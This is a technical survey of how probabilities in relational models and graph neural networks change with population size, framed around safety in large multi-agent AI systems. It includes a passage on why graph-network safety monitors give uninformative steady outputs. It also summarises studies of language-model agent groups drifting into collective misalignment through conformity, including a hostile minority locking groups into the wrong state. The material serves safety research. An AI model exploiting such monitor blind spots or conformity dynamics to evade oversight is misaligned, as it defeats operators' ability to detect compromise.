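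For example, suppose each agent is independently faulty with probability 0.1, and the operators pause the system if at least 12% of the agents are faulty. The faulty share approaches 10% as n grows, so the probability of a pause tends to 0. It is 0.46 with 25 agents, 0.30 with 100, 0.02 with 1,000 and about two in a million with 5,000. A threshold of exactly 10% is critical, so the theorem does not apply, though in this simple case the probability tends to 1/2. A threshold of 10.1% is not critical, but the probability of a pause falls below 0.01 only with about half a million agents.

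Weitkämper's 2022 paper replaces the threshold with a continuous function. Suppose an agent is misled with probability 1/(1 + e^(4−20s)), where s is the share of faulty agents. If each agent is faulty with probability 0.1, the probability of being misled is 0.18 with 20 agents, 0.126 with 200 and 0.119 in the limit. Weitkämper proved that such models are also asymptotically equivalent to projective ones, as long as the function gives exactly 0 or 1 only when the shares are 0 or 1. If the function is smooth, the limit changes gradually with the function's weights, whereas with noisy-or the limit jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the influence is above zero.

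The right model depends on how the agents communicate. If an agent reads messages from everyone it relies on, each additional faulty agent is another chance to be misled, so noisy-or is the natural choice. If it reads a fixed number of randomly chosen messages, only the share of faulty agents matters. Engineers need to know how the number of messages each agent reads grows with the population before they can tell whether the risk levels off or approaches certainty.

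All these results are for directed models. Koponen observes that little is known in general about limits for MLNs, and the previous section showed that some MLNs have no limit.

### Neural networks that read large networks

Graph neural networks are programs that classify networks. Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features. In each layer, the program updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours. After the last layer, it pools the numbers of all nodes and gives a probability for each class. Developers could use such a program as a monitor that reads a record of which agents communicate and estimates the probability that the system is compromised.

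Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks*, proved that many of these programs give nearly the same output for almost all large random networks. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The program combines numbers by weighted averages, which include the attention mechanism of transformers, and by functions in which a small change of input causes only a proportionally small change of output.
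- The features are bounded, and each node draws them independently from the same distribution.
- The networks come from one of several random models. These include block models, independent links whose probability is fixed or falls with n in certain ways, and preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

The proof extends quantifier elimination to averages. In dense networks, the average over a node's neighbours is nearly the same for every node. In sparse networks, neighbourhoods differ, but the share of nodes with each kind of neighbourhood converges as the network grows.

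Adam-Day and colleagues tested three types of graph neural network with random weights on 100 graphs of each size, up to 10,000 nodes. The outputs converged in every random graph model they tried, although more slowly for neural networks with attention. They also converged, again more slowly, on geographic graphs of 1,000 to 90,000 nodes from Alaska, which none of the random graph models describes. The theorem also applies to trained weights, which these experiments did not test.

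This kind of stability is a weakness in a safety monitor, because a steady output is no evidence that the system is safe. If the monitor gives one typical large network a 0.3 probability of being compromised, it gives about 0.3 to nearly all networks from the same random model, including any that are compromised.

Independent features are a doubtful assumption for AI agents that share a model or a prompt. Ahmed (2026), in *Investigating GNN Convergence on Large Randomly Generated Graphs*, gave new nodes features correlated with those of their neighbours. The experiment used 30 networks of each size, from 25 to 2,000 nodes. In sparse networks, with the correlations rescaled so that they did not fade with size, the outputs varied about as much at 2,000 nodes as in small networks. In dense networks, or without rescaling, the outputs converged. Ahmed's theoretical explanation uses several approximations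 and the networks are fairly small, so the outputs in those sparse networks might still converge at larger sizes.

Testing on a single large network may also be misleading. *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs* (2025) describes a network that, with probability 1/2, has no links at all and otherwise forms a ring. Suppose a program labels every node "connected". It makes no mistakes on the ring and is wrong about every node when there are no links, so its true error rate is 1/2. But engineers who test it on one network measure an error rate of 0 or 1, even if the network has a million nodes. The paper proves that the measured error of such programs reliably approaches the true error if and only if the share of nodes with each kind of local neighbourhood approaches a fixed value as the network grows. Otherwise, engineers need to test several independent networks, because adding nodes to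 one does not help.

Ordinary neural networks can converge in a similar way. In *A concentration result for multilayer feedforward neural networks*, Koponen (2026) considers networks with n inputs and a fixed number of layers. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the weights in each layer follow a curve that does not depend on n, the output approaches a single value as n grows. Koponen says independence is probably the most restrictive assumption, because it amounts to feeding the network random noise.

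### When there is no limit, or one between 0 and 1

If each pair of agents in a system of n agents is linked with probability c/n, an agent has about c links on average, however large n is. First-order sentences still have limit probabilities in this model, but the limits can lie strictly between 0 and 1 and can depend on c. For instance, the probability that some three agents are all linked to one another tends to 1 − e^(−c³/6), which is about 0.15 if c is 1 and 0.74 if c is 2.

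If the link probability falls more slowly, as n^(−α) with α between 0 and 1, Shelah and Spencer showed that the zero-one law holds when α is irrational, but that for every rational α some first-order sentence has no limit probability. Engineers could never measure α precisely enough to tell whether it is rational, so they could not tell from measurements whether every first-order sentence has a limit probability.

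Limits can also fail for simpler reasons:

- **Richer statements:** "The agents can be divided into pairs that check each other" is true if n is even and false if it is odd. It is not a first-order sentence, because it refers to a way of pairing up the whole population.
- **Ordered agents:** Suppose agents work in a line that starts with a worker and then alternates between checkers and workers. The probability that the last agent is a checker is 1 for even n and 0 for odd n. Even when limits exist in ordered domains, they need not be 0 or 1. If each agent is faulty with probability 1/2, so is the first one, at every n.
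- **Designs that change with size:** Adam-Day and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a network with link probability 1/2 for even n and 1/n for odd n. The share of agents without links is near 0 in large even populations and near 0.37 in large odd ones. The example is artificial, but engineers do reorganise systems as they grow, and a limit for one design does not carry over to the next.

Benedikt and Zhukovskii (2026), in *A logical approach to concentration*, studied random networks of n nodes where the link probability is either fixed or equal to n^(−α), with α irrational and between 0 and 1. They proved that a wide class of quantities built from sums, averages and maxima concentrates, meaning that the ratio of the quantity to its average value approaches 1 as n grows. The number of links is one such quantity, but the sine of that number does not settle down, because a change that is tiny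 relative to the total can still take the sine through its whole range.

### How large is large enough?

A proof that a probability has a limit may not show how large the population must be before the probability stays close to that limit. In the first table, tests on 10, 20 and 100 agents with link probability 0.01 would suggest that the probability had settled at 0, although its limit is 1. A limit of 0 for a dangerous event can be just as misleading, because the probability may rise before it falls towards 0, as it does in the directed breach model of the previous section.

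To use a limit, engineers need a rate, meaning a bound on how far the probability can still be from its limit at each population size. The proof of the zero-one law gives one such bound, n^r(1 − δ)^(n−r). With link probability 1/2, it becomes useful quickly for patterns around two agents. For five agents, however, it stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until n is about 1,100. For ten agents, it stays above 1 until n is about 120,000. The true probabilities may converge sooner, but the bound does not guarantee it.

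Other quantities settle down at their own rates. With link probability 1/2, the most connected agent in a large network has about n/2 + √(0.5 n ln n) links. For 5,000 agents, the second term adds 146 links to 2,500, or 6%. For 20 agents, it would add 5.5 to 10, although the formula is only rough at that size. An engineer who assumed that every agent has about n/2 links would be nearly right for the large system but could badly underestimate the reach of one compromised agent in the small one. Benedikt and Zhukovskii derive a weaker bound, a constant times √(n ln n), from a general method that also works for many quantities whose exact rates nobody has calculated.

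Convergence rates matter even more when the model's weights are uncertain. Weitkämper proved that convergence is uniform for models with smooth functions of shares. If each weight lies in a known closed and bounded range, a single population size exists beyond which the probability is close to its limit for all weights in those ranges. Engineers can then rely on the limit without knowing the exact weights. But the proof only shows that such a size exists, so they have to find it for their own model by calculation or simulation.

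## Adjusting a model so that it carries over to other sizes

A formula with a fixed weight can gain influence as the number of agents grows, so the obvious fix is to make the weight depend on that number. Modellers can learn the right weight for each size from data or calculate it with a general rule. They can also keep all the weights small or refit the model at the size they care about.

### Learning how the weights should change

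*Adaptive Markov Logic Networks* (Jain, Barthels and Beetz, 2010) studies domains in which each object is related to a limited number of others. For example, every child has two biological parents. If a domain contains n possible parents, including the real ones, the probability that a given one is a parent of a given child is 2/n. Weights learned at one domain size do not generally produce the correct probability at another.

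Adding the hard rule "every child has exactly two parents" corrects this probability but not others. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a parent and child who both have or both lack some property are four times as likely to be linked as a pair in which only one has it. They calculated the probability that a particular candidate, out of four, is a child's parent when both that candidate and the child have the property. The correct answer is 0.83, but a model trained on 10 children and 20 parents gave 0.62, and one trained on 200 children and 400 parents gave 0.60. The extra data did not help, because it came from a larger domain.

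An adaptive MLN replaces each weight with a function of the domain size m, W(m) = a + b ln m + cm. Learning the function takes three steps:

1. Collect databases of several sizes.
2. Learn a separate set of weights from each database.
3. For each formula, choose a, b and c so that the curve passes as close as possible to the learned weights.

The second step is hard because many sets of weights can describe the same distribution at one size and different distributions at others. Jain and colleagues use a model of students who choose courses. With 20 courses, adding 2 to the weight for being a Bachelor's student and subtracting 0.1 from the weight of every formula about a Bachelor's student and a course leaves the distribution unchanged, because each such student has one true grounding per course. With 40 courses, the same changes lower the odds that a student is a Bachelor's student by a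 factor of e², or about 7. Jain and colleagues therefore fix some weights in advance, using the frequencies in the data.

They tested the method on simulated students who each take six courses. Six of the courses on offer are always for beginners and the rest are advanced. The training databases each had 45 students and between 12 and 36 courses. The correct probability that a Master's student takes a given advanced course falls from 0.5 with 14 courses to 0.25 with 22. The adaptive MLN followed this decline accurately. An ordinary MLN, trained on one database as large as all the adaptive MLN's training databases combined, had a relative error of more than 90%.

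These results cover sizes inside or near the training range. A jump from 20 agents to 5,000 is much riskier, because the data may not determine the shape of the curve. For example, ln m and the straight line that meets it at m = 12 and m = 36 differ by at most 0.15 between those sizes, but at m = 5,000 the logarithm gives a weight of 8.5 and the line gives 231.

### Dividing each weight by the number of connections

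The domain-size aware MLNs of Mittal and colleagues need data from only one domain size. The modeller divides each formula's weight by a number calculated from the formula and the domain sizes. For each atomic statement in the formula, the modeller multiplies together the domain sizes of the formula's variables that do not appear in that statement. These products form the formula's connection vector, and the largest is the divisor.

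In the formula R(x) ∧ Q(y), R(x) lacks y and Q(y) lacks x. If x ranges over 20 agents and y over 300 tools, the connection vector is (300, 20), because each agent can be paired with 300 tools and each tool with 20 agents. The modeller therefore divides the weight by the larger entry, 300. If both variables range over the same n agents, the vector is (n, n) and the divisor is n. In R(x) ∧ Q(x), both parts contain the formula's only variable, so every entry is 1 and the weight stays the same.

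For the rule "if x relies on y and y is faulty, then x is faulty", the vector is (1, n, n), so the divisor is n. The table shows how dividing by n changes the running example, in which Faulty(x) has weight −2.

| Agents | A given agent faulty, rule weight 1.5 | A given agent faulty, rule weight 1.5/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.072 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 0.069 |
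| Limit | 0 | 0.066 |

The rescaled probability still changes with n but levels off at a limit that depends on the weight. With a weight of 3/n instead of 1.5/n, the limit is 0.032.

However, rescaling does not rule out sudden changes. If Faulty(x) has weight 0 and the rule has weight 3/n, about half the agents in a large population are faulty. If the rule has weight 6/n, either about 7% or about 93% are faulty, with equal probability. The change from one likely outcome to two happens at 4/n. A modeller who slightly misjudges a weight near this point could miss the possibility that most agents fail together.

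The method is meant for applying weights learned on small domains to much larger ones. In experiments on three benchmark MLNs, Mittal and colleagues found that it performed significantly better than existing methods.

### When one formula needs two divisors

*Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (Weitkämper, 2021), an early version of the 2025 article, gives two formulas for which the method fails. One has the form P → R(x), where P is a statement about the whole system. In the running example, this could be "if there is an alert, then agent x is paused", with weight 2. The single possible alert appears in the groundings for all n agents, so the connection vector is (n, 1) and the divisor is n.

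| Weight | Agents | Alert | A given agent paused, if there is an alert | A given agent paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.00001 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5,000 | below 10^(−1,200) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2/n | 20 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 2/n | 5,000 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the original weight, an alert has the right effect on each agent but almost never happens in a large system. Rescaling the weight keeps the rate of alerts stable, but they then hardly affect the agents. The probability that a given agent is paused tends to 1/2 in both models, whatever the weight.

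The other formula is P ∧ Q(x) ∧ R(x, y), for example "there is a breach, x is faulty and x relies on y". Its connection vector is (n², n, 1), so the weight w is divided by n². But Faulty(A) appears in only n of the groundings, so their combined effect on its log-odds is at most n × w/n² = w/n, which tends to 0. For any positive w, the probability that A is faulty therefore tends to 1/2, whereas without rescaling it tends to 1.

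Weitkämper also considers other ways to combine the entries. Adding them would give an even larger divisor. Their geometric mean, which is √n for the alert formula, would be too small for the alert and too large for the agents. It would slow the drift of both probabilities without stopping it. If the connection numbers of a formula's statements grow at different rates, no single divisor suits all the statements.

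### Rescaling in a directed model

Weitkämper avoids this problem by rescaling a directed model instead. In such a model, a formula affects only one relation, so there is only one number of connections to correct for. The result is domain-size aware relational logistic regression. The log-odds of a statement are

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where s₁ is the share of possible groundings for which the first formula is true, and so on. A formula with no extra variables counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

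In a directed version of the alert example, Paused(x) depends on Alert. That dependence involves no other agents, so it needs no rescaling, and the probability of a pause during an alert stays at 0.88 as the number of agents grows. The modeller sets the probability of an alert separately.

A modeller can also calculate the limits from the weights. Consider a model with three relations:

- Update, "the operator has installed a bad update", has log-odds −2.
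- Faulty(x) has log-odds −2, plus 2 if there is a bad update.
- Breach has log-odds −4, plus 10 times the share of faulty agents.

The calculation follows the order of the relations:

1. A bad update has probability 0.119.
2. Each agent is faulty with probability 0.5 after a bad update and 0.119 otherwise. The faults are independent once we know whether there was a bad update, so by the law of large numbers the faulty share approaches the same values.
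3. The limit probability of a breach is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731 after a bad update and 0.057 otherwise.
4. The overall limit is 0.119 × 0.731 + 0.881 × 0.057 = 0.137.

With 20 agents, the exact probability is 0.145, so the limit is already a good approximation. The calculation must treat the two cases separately because the faulty share approaches a fixed value as the system grows, while the update remains a single random event.

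Weitkämper proves that this method works for every model of this type. But the models are not projective. In a small example, the probability of a statement about one object falls from 0.37 to 0.34 when a second object is added.

### Shares or absolute numbers?

According to Weitkämper, rescaled weights are appropriate when an outcome depends on a proportion, and raw weights when it depends on an absolute number. For example, the effectiveness of the teaching a student receives depends on the share of lessons that are good, but whether the student can read depends on the number of good lessons, because enough of them will eventually teach anyone to read.

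A single model may need both kinds of weight. Weitkämper describes a lake whose pollution depends on the share of incoming streams that are polluted and on the number of people who pollute it directly. For a system of agents, engineers might use shares to model majority votes and absolute numbers to model leaked passwords.

Rescaling is sometimes harmful. Suppose a model of whether a certain man committed a crime includes a negative weight because he is probably innocent if somebody else did it. One other culprit is enough to make his guilt unlikely, however many suspects there are. Dividing the weight by the number of suspects would reduce that culprit's effect as the number of suspects grows.

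Random sampling is a reason to rescale even when the outcome depends on an absolute number. If inspectors observe a random sample of a school's lessons, the number of good lessons they see depends mostly on how many they attend. Weitkämper recommends using the share of good lessons instead, because it should be about the same in the sample as in the whole school.

### Data from one size cannot choose the rescaling

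Koponen warns that weights learned on one domain can lose their meaning on a sufficiently large one. Rescaling can restore an influence to the weights, but the modeller has to decide how they should change, and data from a single size cannot settle this. In the breach model above, the share of faulty agents has weight 10. With 20 agents, this is the same as adding 0.5 to the log-odds for each faulty agent. Other rules also give 0.5 at that size:

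| Added to the log-odds for each faulty agent | Breach, 20 agents | Breach, 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.145 | above 0.999 |
| 10/n | 0.145 | 0.137 |
| 200/n² | 0.145 | 0.018 |

No test with 20 agents can distinguish these three models, because they give every event the same probability at that size. Researchers who propose rescaling choose between such models in different ways. Jain and colleagues learn the function from databases of several sizes, and Weitkämper relies on the meaning of the model and on how the data were collected. Mittal and colleagues use the largest connection number, which Weitkämper describes as a pragmatic choice that worked well in practice. None of these is a general criterion. To justify a rescaling, engineers need either tests at several sizes or knowledge of how the agents affect one another.

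Adjusting the weights may not be enough if the model is not structurally projective, meaning that no choice of weights makes the small model match the marginal of the large one. For example, in the earlier MLN with the single formula "x is faulty and relies on y", A is faulty with probability 0.50 at every weight when A and B are the only agents and neither relies on itself or the other.

Suppose we rescale this formula's weight to 2/n. Given the same absence of links between A and B, the probability that A is faulty becomes 0.60 with three agents, 0.72 with 20 and 0.73 with 5,000. With a fixed weight, it would rise to 1. But the two-agent model still gives 0.50, whatever function of n we use for the weight. A modeller can choose the weight so that one particular probability is right at every size, but other probabilities will then generally be wrong.

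### A bound based on the spread of the weights

In *Understanding Domain-Size Generalization in Markov Logic Networks*, Chen, Weitkämper and Malhotra (2024) studied how much the probabilities for a small group can change when the group joins a larger population and the weights stay the same. They found that the maximum change depends on how much the possible patterns among a few agents differ in weight.

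For any two agents in a model with rules about pairs, the total weight of the true groundings that involve both agents depends on which statements about them are true. The spread s is the difference between the largest and smallest possible totals. In the running example, two groundings of the reliance rule involve both agents, and at most one of them can be false. Each has weight 1.5, so the total is either 3 or 1.5, and s is 1.5.

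Let Qₘ be the distribution for m agents on their own. Their Theorem 6.1 states that for every possible world of those m agents,

Qₘ(world)/Δ ≤ probability of the same world among n agents ≤ Δ × Qₘ(world)

For rules about pairs, ln Δ = m(n − m)s, because there are m(n − m) pairs with one agent inside the group and one outside. Rules about larger sets of agents add further terms of the same kind. Rules about single agents add nothing, because no single agent can be both inside and outside the group.

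The proof splits the weight of each large world into three factors: one from the m agents, one from the other n − m, and one from the sets that contain agents from both groups. Only the last factor can shift the probabilities of the m agents. Replacing this factor with its largest possible value in one place and its smallest in another gives the bound.

Chen and colleagues use this bound to show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the marginal for the m agents and Qₘ is at most ln Δ. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the spread is zero, Δ is 1 and the model is projective.

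### Can the bound certify a safety figure?

A group of 20 agents out of 5,000 forms 20 × 4,980 = 99,600 pairs with agents outside the group. With a spread of 1.5, ln Δ is 149,400, so the theorem allows the probabilities to change by up to a factor of e^149,400, which gives engineers no information. To guarantee that no probability changes by more than 10%, the spread would have to be below about one millionth, and the rule would then have almost no effect on any pair.

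Dividing the weight by 5,000 improves the bound, but it is still very loose for 20 agents, where ln Δ is about 30 and the probability can change by a factor of about 10 trillion. The bound can be informative for a single agent. An agent on its own is faulty with probability 0.119. With the rescaled weight, Δ is about 4.5, so the agent's probability of being faulty among 5,000 agents must be between 0.027 and 0.53. The true value is 0.066.

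Chen and colleagues prove that some worlds reach the extreme weights on which the bound relies, but acknowledge that those limits are loose for almost all worlds. The bound can also be very large when the probabilities do not change with domain size. The projective network from an earlier section, in which nodes of the same colour are linked with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1, has a spread of ln 9, or about 2.2. For 20 nodes out of 5,000, ln Δ is about 219,000, although the probabilities for the 20 nodes are exactly the same in both domains. A large Δ is therefore not evidence of drift, and the theorem is more useful for guiding how weights are learned than for certifying safety.

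### Keeping the weights small

The bound suggests learning weights that fit the data but have a small spread. Regularisation, a standard technique in statistics, does this by subtracting a penalty for large weights from the measure of fit. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values in L1 regularisation and to the sum of their squares in L2. Most MLNs have some pattern in which no formula is true, so its total weight is 0. Pulling the weights towards 0 therefore brings the total weights of the other patterns closer to 0, which reduces the spread. Dividing weights by domain size has the same effect.

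Chen and colleagues compared L1 regularisation, L2 regularisation and domain-size aware Markov logic networks with ordinary learning without a penalty, using four datasets. They drew 20 small training samples from each dataset, learned the weights and measured the probability that the model gave to larger samples from the same dataset. They penalised only formulas with more than one variable, because the others do not affect the bound.

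| Dataset | Training sample | Full dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and Smokers (simulated friendships and smoking habits) | 20 people | 500 people | Domain-size aware MLNs best; L2 an exception to the general gains |
| IMDB (films, actors and directors) | 50 people | 268 people | L1 and L2 better than domain-size aware MLNs |
| WebKB (university web pages) | 50 people | 746 people | All three similar |
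| Nations (features and relations of countries) | 5 nations | 14 nations | L1 and L2 better than domain-size aware MLNs |

Apart from L2 on Friends and Smokers, all the methods made the larger samples more probable by several orders of magnitude, and the gains grew with sample size. The gain per statement is small, because the probability of a dataset is a product over very many statements. A population of 500 people has about 250,000 statements about friendship, so if a model made such a dataset a million times more probable, the average gain per statement would be about 0.006%.

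The results also give no clear reason to change the weights with domain size. L1 and L2 regularisation use the same weights for every domain, but did better than domain-size aware MLNs on two of the four datasets. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which approach is generally preferable. However, the largest domain tested was only 25 times the size of the training sample. Regularisation makes the weights smaller, but they still do not change with domain size, so if a model's probabilities drift to extremes as the domain grows, regularisation only delays this.

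### Matching statistics at the target size

In *Relational Marginal Problems*, Kuželka and colleagues (2018) start from statistics instead of weights. A relational marginal is the probability that a formula is true for randomly chosen objects, such as the share of agents that are faulty. The modeller estimates these statistics from a small sample and looks for a distribution over the large domain that reproduces them. Usually many distributions do, so the modeller picks the one with the greatest entropy, which adds the least structure beyond the statistics. This distribution is an MLN, and its weights are right for the target size by construction.

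This approach is difficult because the modeller has to fit the weights on the large domain. Chen and colleagues call it sound, but they consider it unclear whether it can be applied in practice and warn that it can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

The result also depends on which statistics the modeller chooses. Suppose 2 of 20 agents are faulty, and the sound agent relies on the faulty one in 9 of the 36 pairs of a sound agent and a faulty one. The modeller matches two statistics for 5,000 agents: 10% of agents are faulty, and the reliance rule is false for 9 of every 380 ordered pairs of different agents.

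The maximum-entropy model matches both averages by making about 5% of the agents faulty with probability 0.94 and about 95% faulty with probability 0.06. In both cases, sound agents rely on faulty ones in half of the possible pairs instead of a quarter. The model includes the possibility that almost all the agents fail together because the two averages do not rule it out, although the sample contains no evidence of it.

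A large population can't match this sample's statistic for pairs of faulty agents, though adding that statistic to the model seems like a natural correction. Among 20 agents with 2 faulty, the probability that both agents in a randomly chosen pair are faulty is 2/380, or 0.005. If 10% of 5,000 agents are faulty on average, this probability must be at least 0.00998. The modeller would have to average over many samples to get a value that a large population can match.

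The approach also assumes that the sample's statistics hold for the whole population. This is reasonable for 20 agents picked at random from a running system, but a modeller who tests 20 agents on their own could fit a model of the right size to the wrong statistics.

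## What experiments with groups of AI agents show about group size

Repeating a test at several sizes can show how a model's weights should change with n, which a test at one size cannot. Researchers have now done this with groups of language-model agents that choose between two options and influence one another. The results fit simple equations, which also give predictions for untested sizes.

### Agreeing on a word

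In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game, in which agents settle on a shared word without central instruction. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent sees only its last five encounters, and its prompt does not mention that it belongs to a larger group.

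Because calling a language model for every choice would cost too much in large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to pick each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories, then simulated agents that choose with those probabilities. They tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words with social meaning, with 1,000 runs per setting. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's description of the study for City St George's, University of London.

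For every model and word pair, the groups that reached agreement favoured one word more strongly as they grew, until the outcome was certain. The table shows GPT-4o's results for the words "White" and "African". A single agent has no preference between these words.

| Agents | Probability that the group agrees on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

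(The October 2025 preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), gives 0.626 for three agents and the same figures for the other sizes.)

All the agents end up with the same word, so these probabilities also apply to each agent. A given agent ends up with "African" about 60% of the time in a group of three and practically always in a group of 1,000. If the agents did not interact, the probability would stay at about 50% whatever the group size.

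The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. With "short" and "tall", two Llama agents are enough. With "Black" and "White", Qwen groups remain unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. The favoured word can also change with group size. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to agree on "gay". Engineers who tested only groups of five or fewer would miss this reversal.

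However, Llama groups above a certain size reached agreement less often when the word pair was "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

### Why chance decides small groups

Flint and colleagues explain these results with mean-field theory, which tracks the share of agents in each state and ignores which agent is which. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j)

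The product xᵢxⱼ is the probability that a random pair has memories i and j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then moves to memory k. The double sum is therefore the rate at which agents enter memory k. The term −x_k subtracts the rate at which they leave it, since each encounter updates an agent's memory.

The equation contains no randomness, so in it every group that starts with empty memories follows the same path to the same outcome. This is exact only for an infinite group, because chance makes the shares fluctuate in a finite one. If each of n agents picks its first word by a coin toss, the share that picks "African" typically differs from one half by 0.5/√n, which is 29 percentage points for three agents and 1.6 for 1,000. A large group therefore stays close to the path that the equation predicts, while in a small group an early imbalance can fill most of the agents'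 memories with one word, which the agents then stick to.

Even a certain outcome can depend on the starting point. The preprint by Flint and colleagues reports which agreements are stable, meaning that a large group returns to them after a small disturbance. For GPT-4o, agreement on "White" and agreement on "African" are both stable. A large group that starts with empty memories reaches "African", but one that has already agreed on "White" would tend to keep it. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, which explains why large groups fail to settle.

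### Groups that get stuck against their own leaning

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which, at each step, one random agent receives a list of all the other agents' opinions and chooses which of two opinions to support. Agents have no memory of earlier steps. The main experiments used 50 agents, nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects from immigration to tea and coffee.

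Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for almost all models and opinion pairs, an agent chooses the first opinion with a probability close to

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The conformity strength β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h is the agent's own leaning. If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent chooses the first opinion with probability 0.60 when the group is evenly split, 0.92 when three quarters of the group support it, and 0.17 when one quarter does.

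This formula determines when a large group can remain in a state that goes against its members' leaning:

1. Count the first opinion as 1 and the second as −1. An agent's average choice is then 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(β(m + h)).
2. The group stops changing when this average equals the current value of m, so m = tanh(β(m + h)).
3. Plotted against m, the left side is a straight line with slope 1 and the right side is an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is β. If β is at most 1, they cross once and the group has one stable state. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable states and the middle one is a tipping point between them.
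4. At the boundary between these cases, the curve just touches the line, so its slope there is 1. The slope is β(1 − m²), which gives m = ±√(1 − 1/β).
5. Putting this value back into the equation gives the largest leaning at which two stable states can exist: |h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β), where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

For β = 2, the boundary is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. It rises with β, from 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.43 at β = 3, so agents that conform more can get stuck against a stronger leaning.

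With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the stable states are m = 0.97 and m = −0.93, and the tipping point is m = −0.20. If fewer than about 40% of a large group initially support the first opinion, support usually falls to 3% or 4%, even though every agent leans towards that opinion.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the two-state region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the region's boundary by starting groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion they leaned against. They ran ten simulations for each of 20 opinion pairs per model, and the boundary correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed stuck from those where they recovered. They also found that a hostile minority can push some groups into the wrong state, where they remain after the minority leaves.

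"Wrong" here only means contrary to the agents' leaning. Many of the opinion pairs are political questions on which people disagree, so a stuck group is not necessarily dangerous. The safety concern is that a group could also get stuck on complying with a harmful request, even though its agents lean towards refusing.

### Size matters even if each agent responds in the same way

The formula for P(m) does not contain n, but the group's behaviour still depends on it. Suppose a group starts evenly split. The leaning pushes m in one direction at a steady rate of βh per round, where a round is n updates. Chance pushes it in either direction with variance 2/n per round, and conformity then amplifies whatever imbalance results. For β above 1 and a small h, the probability that the group first settles on the side it leans towards is approximately Φ(βh√(n/(β − 1))), where Φ is the cumulative normal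 distribution. With β = 2, this gives:

| Agents | Leaning h = 0.1 | Leaning h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first column is close to GPT-4o's results in the naming game. This does not prove that the same mechanism produces both, because the two games have different rules and a different h would fit less well. But the formula suggests why the naming game's thresholds are so far apart. The probability depends on h√n, so a preference one tenth as strong requires 100 times as many agents to make the outcome equally certain. A preference too weak to notice in one agent can therefore determine what a large group does.

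Larger groups also stay stuck longer. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group of 20 that starts in full agreement on the wrong side takes about 440 rounds on average to reach full agreement on the right side. A group of 50 takes about 48,000 rounds, because many more agents have to deviate by chance at about the same time. Someone who tests 20 agents could therefore conclude that groups correct themselves, even though a larger group of the same agents would stay stuck for as long as anyone was likely to run it.

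### What this means for Markov logic weights

A Markov logic network with one formula reproduces this behaviour. The formula is "A(x) if and only if A(y)", where A(x) means that agent x supports the first opinion, and it has weight w for every ordered pair of agents.

Suppose k of the other n − 1 agents support the first opinion. If agent x supports it too, the 2k groundings that pair x with those agents are true. If x supports the second opinion, the 2(n − 1 − k) groundings that pair it with the rest are true instead. The log-odds that x supports the first opinion are therefore 2w(2k − (n − 1)), or 2w(n − 1)m if m describes the other agents. In the formula for P(m) without a leaning, the log-odds are 2βm. So

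β = w(n − 1), or about wn

If agents update one at a time with these probabilities, the long-run probability of each combination of opinions equals its probability under the MLN. The table compares a fixed weight with one that falls as 1/n.

| Agents | β with weight 0.04 | Typical long-run state | β with weight 2/n | Typical long-run state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | Centred on an even split | 2 | About 98% on one side |
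| 50 | 2 | About 98% on one side | 2 | About 98% on one side |
| 500 | 20 | All on one side | 2 | About 98% on one side |

With the fixed weight, a group of 20 agents has one stable state and a group of 50 has two. Conformity strength would be 25 times as high with 500 agents as with 20.

De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly agents respond to the share of the group that holds an opinion. They tested three models and three opinion pairs in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents. The response stayed about as strong or became slightly stronger as the groups grew, and the absolute number of agents holding an opinion hardly mattered. Giving each agent a weight proportional to 1/n therefore fits these results and a fixed weight does not, which is evidence for rescaling in this case.

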